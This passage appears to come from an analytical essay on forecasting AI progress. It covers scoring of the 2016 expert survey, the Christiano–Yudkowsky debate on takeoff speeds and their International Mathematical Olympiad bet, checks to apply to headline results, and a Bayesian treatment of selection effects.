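The method also leaves out new abilities, because any progress from zero would count as an infinite jump. The researchers argue that an important new ability would also show up as a jump on some broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That works only if someone is tracking that measure, and the researchers admit they may have overlooked some.

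### How the 2016 survey did

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, giving each a random selection of questions. Some were asked when it would be feasible for a program to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without using knowledge of particular games. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year. The median answers were a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, but only about 20 people answered each version of the question.

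Agent57 beat the human baseline in all 57 standard games less than four years later. Grace (2020) argued in *Atari early* that the task had therefore probably become feasible earlier than the median forecast. Grace's main doubts were about the wording, since the testers were probably not top players, "game-specific knowledge" is ambiguous, and there are hundreds of Atari games.

The choice of games gives some reassurance on the last point, because researchers had drawn 50 of the 57 at random from 123 suitable games. If there were five games among the 123 that Agent57 couldn't master, the draw would have had only about a 7% chance of missing all five. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because researchers had spent eight years developing methods on the games that were drawn.

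Even if the Atari task was met early, that does little to discredit the experts, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Scoring many forecasts together is a better test. Levermore (2023) did this for 32 short-term tasks, including Atari, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine to be feasible after five and a half years, and he judged that ten were.

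The experts' Brier score was 0.19, better than the 0.25 they would have gotten by forecasting 50% every time. Levermore also scored altered versions of their forecasts.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As given | 0.19 |
| Every task 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| Every task 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Every task 1.5 times sooner or later | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

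Most of the experts' success came from getting the overall pace right. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks would succeed could have given each a 28% chance and scored about 0.22, so the experts' knowledge of particular tasks improved the score only modestly. Their real advantage may have been larger, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had stated. He also made some subjective decisions about which tasks AI had achieved.

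AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing text and code, but slower in robotics and game playing, except for the early Atari result. The survey took place a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the headlines may have led researchers to expect too much from games.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on long-term risks, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had answers, and the institute reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Nobody yet knows whether people who do well on such questions also do well on distant ones. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it plans to compare short-run and medium-run accuracy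 as its questions for 2030 are settled.

### Christiano's case for steady progress

Surveys can show whether forecasters got the pace right, but not why progress is steady in some places and abrupt in others. Christiano (2018) offered an explanation in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the real thing. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would itself transform the world, so the change should be under way before the most powerful systems arrive.

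Christiano turned this into a prediction about the economy. World output now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Christiano allows for jumps in neglected fields such as computer Go, but expects the work that leads to transformative AI to be crowded. Nuclear weapons are a hard case for him because they produced one of the largest jumps that AI Impacts found, and the project that built them, which cost about \$23 billion in 2018 money, was not neglected by the end. Christiano regards them as the outer limit of what is plausible for AI. He argued that they needed a few more years of work and spending before they became much more cost-effective than conventional weapons.

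### Yudkowsky's two replies

Yudkowsky's first reply is that someone can always find a smooth measure afterwards. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose intelligence, on a scale like IQ, triples every year. One year it goes from 5 to 15, and a minor journal publishes a paper about it. Another year it goes from 66 to 200, and society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, but only someone who already knew which level mattered could have predicted the change in society.

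Yudkowsky called the appeal to smooth trends "sort of a shell game", because people point to a smooth line, such as a language model's loss, and expect the abilities they care about to improve smoothly too. In 2026 OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76. Forecasters could not have told from the earlier losses that this would happen at 0.76.

Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any benchmark people already use, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a measure if he disliked those. This is a good answer for anything people can measure in advance, because a smooth trend on a measure Christiano named before the result is evidence for his view. But it does not help with abilities that have no good measure yet, and those may be the most important.

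Yudkowsky's second reply is that the decisive field may be neglected too. When the Wright brothers flew, plenty of money was going into transport but very little into aeroplanes. Likewise, huge spending on AI in general would not guarantee that several teams were pursuing the idea that turned out to matter. Christiano thinks an idea can stay neglected only while it is worth little, because more competitors pursue it as its value grows. They disagree about whether investors can recognise the right path before anyone has shown that it works.

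Yudkowsky also points to human evolution, where a fairly small change to an ape's brain led to language, science and spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to do science, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful at every stage. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the comparison, but it doesn't show that AI's usefulness will grow smoothly.

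The record since 2015 supports part of each view. Go was a neglected field and progress in it jumped sharply, as Christiano's account would suggest. The 2026 break in pretraining loss is harder for his account to explain, because it happened at a leading company in a very crowded field, although part of it was the end of a stall. His account also becomes too easy to defend if people call a field neglected only after it has jumped. He and Yudkowsky had that problem with EfficientZero, where they disagreed about how hard DeepMind had been trying. A fairer test would record the number of teams and their budgets beforehand.

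### The olympiad forecasts

The two men did find one short-term question on which their forecasts differed. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six hard problems over two days. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025, and a few months later Christiano (2022) published their probabilities in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The table adds forecasts that others made in 2022 on slightly different terms.

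| Forecaster | Chance of AI gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the risk tournament | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| Experts in the risk tournament | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% |
| A commenter on Christiano's post | 30% |
| An online prediction market | 40% to 58% |

The market figures are weak evidence of what most people thought, because a single trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%.

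In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result at the International Math Olympiad. According to the researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), its model worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet or other tools, and proofs written in ordinary language. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) singled out the olympiad result as particularly surprising to its forecasters.

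It took some time to settle who had won. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before that year's contest. Christiano wrote on the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he hoped to use the stricter condition because it was more precise. The market eventually resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result.

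Yudkowsky had thought an AI winning gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so by a simple calculation the win doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being right. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10%, because both had expected that result.

Even the doubling is probably too much, because neither man had spent long on the question. One commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05, which would raise the probability that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster from 50% to only 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

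He had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very abrupt one, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He said he would update less if the AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. In 2025, OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and missed the last, which was the hardest by his definition.

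Christiano also said that the result would reveal little about progress in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. But OpenAI's olympiad model came out of general work on reasoning models, one of the most crowded fields in AI, rather than heavy investment in theorem proving. Wei stressed that it did not rely on a narrow method built for the task. As with the Atlantic record, a technology that had been improving elsewhere suddenly became good enough to compete, a kind of jump that forecasters will miss if they watch only the field in question.

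### Six checks on a headline

A reader who sees a striking new result can check several things before changing a forecast. Each mattered in at least one of the cases so far.

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| What was the earlier trend? | DQN's second version was between 1.4 years behind trend and 13.8 years ahead, depending on how one interprets two earlier results. |
| How much of the gain remains with equal resources? | The best Atari median in 2017 was 434%, but 223% for programs limited to DQN's 200 million frames. |
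| Did anyone tune the older method for this test? | Rainbow overtook SimPLe's first published scores after researchers changed three settings. |
| How many attempts produced the score? | CURL reported its best score during training, and fell behind the retuned Rainbow when both faced the same test. |
| How hard had people tried before? | Very small teams had written the best Go programs before AlphaGo. |
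| Does the gain carry over to other tasks? | A DQN network trained on one Atari game could not play another well. |

The most important checks depend on what is being forecast. Comparing algorithms given equal resources matters for judging how much they have improved, but not for predicting the next record score, as Brundage's Atari forecasts showed.

Some checks also take time. A reader can look up the earlier trend and the computing power on the day of the announcement, if the company publishes them. But researchers took ten months to show how well shallow features could do against DQN. Until someone retunes the older methods, the apparent size of a leap is provisional and more likely to shrink than grow.

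A gain on a problem few people had worked on is just as real, but it is weak evidence about fields where dozens of well-funded teams compete.

### The most striking of ten projects

People hear about spectacular successes and seldom about other projects, which makes leaps look more common than they are. For example, suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to the view that leaps are common in AI. Any given project has a 30% chance of producing a leap if that view is right, and a 10% chance if it is wrong.

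The reader picks one project in advance, and it produces a leap. By Bayes' rule, the probability that leaps are common becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.56$$

Now suppose that ten independent projects were under way, and the reader hears only about the most striking one. It will be a leap if at least one of the ten succeeded. The chance of that is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%, if leaps are common, and $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, if they are not. The news was likely either way, so it should move the reader much less:

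$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.97}{0.3 \times 0.97 + 0.7 \times 0.65} = 0.39$$

| What the reader learns | Probability that leaps are common |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| A project chosen in advance produced a leap | 56% |
| The most striking of 10 projects was a leap | 39% |
| The most striking of 50 projects was a leap | 30% |
| Exactly 1 of 10 projects produced a leap | 12% |
| Exactly 3 of 10 projects produced leaps | 67% |

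With 50 projects, the headline is almost worthless as evidence, because at least one leap was nearly certain on either view. The two bottom rows show how much the unreported projects matter. If there were ten projects and the reader learns that the other nine produced nothing remarkable, the same headline becomes evidence against the view that leaps are common, because on that view we would expect about three leaps.

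Real AI projects are not fully independent, because they share hardware, published ideas and often staff. Ten similar projects may amount to only three or four independent ones, in which case a headline result deserves somewhat more weight than the ten-project calculation gives it. The selection effect also doesn't change the size of any single leap. AlphaGo Zero's lead over other Go programs would have been the same however many other projects had failed.

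Forecasters can best avoid being misled by headline results by choosing their questions before the answers are known, as in the 2016 survey and the 2022 tournament. Levermore's 32 tasks included those on which AI had made disappointing progress, and such results rarely make headlines.
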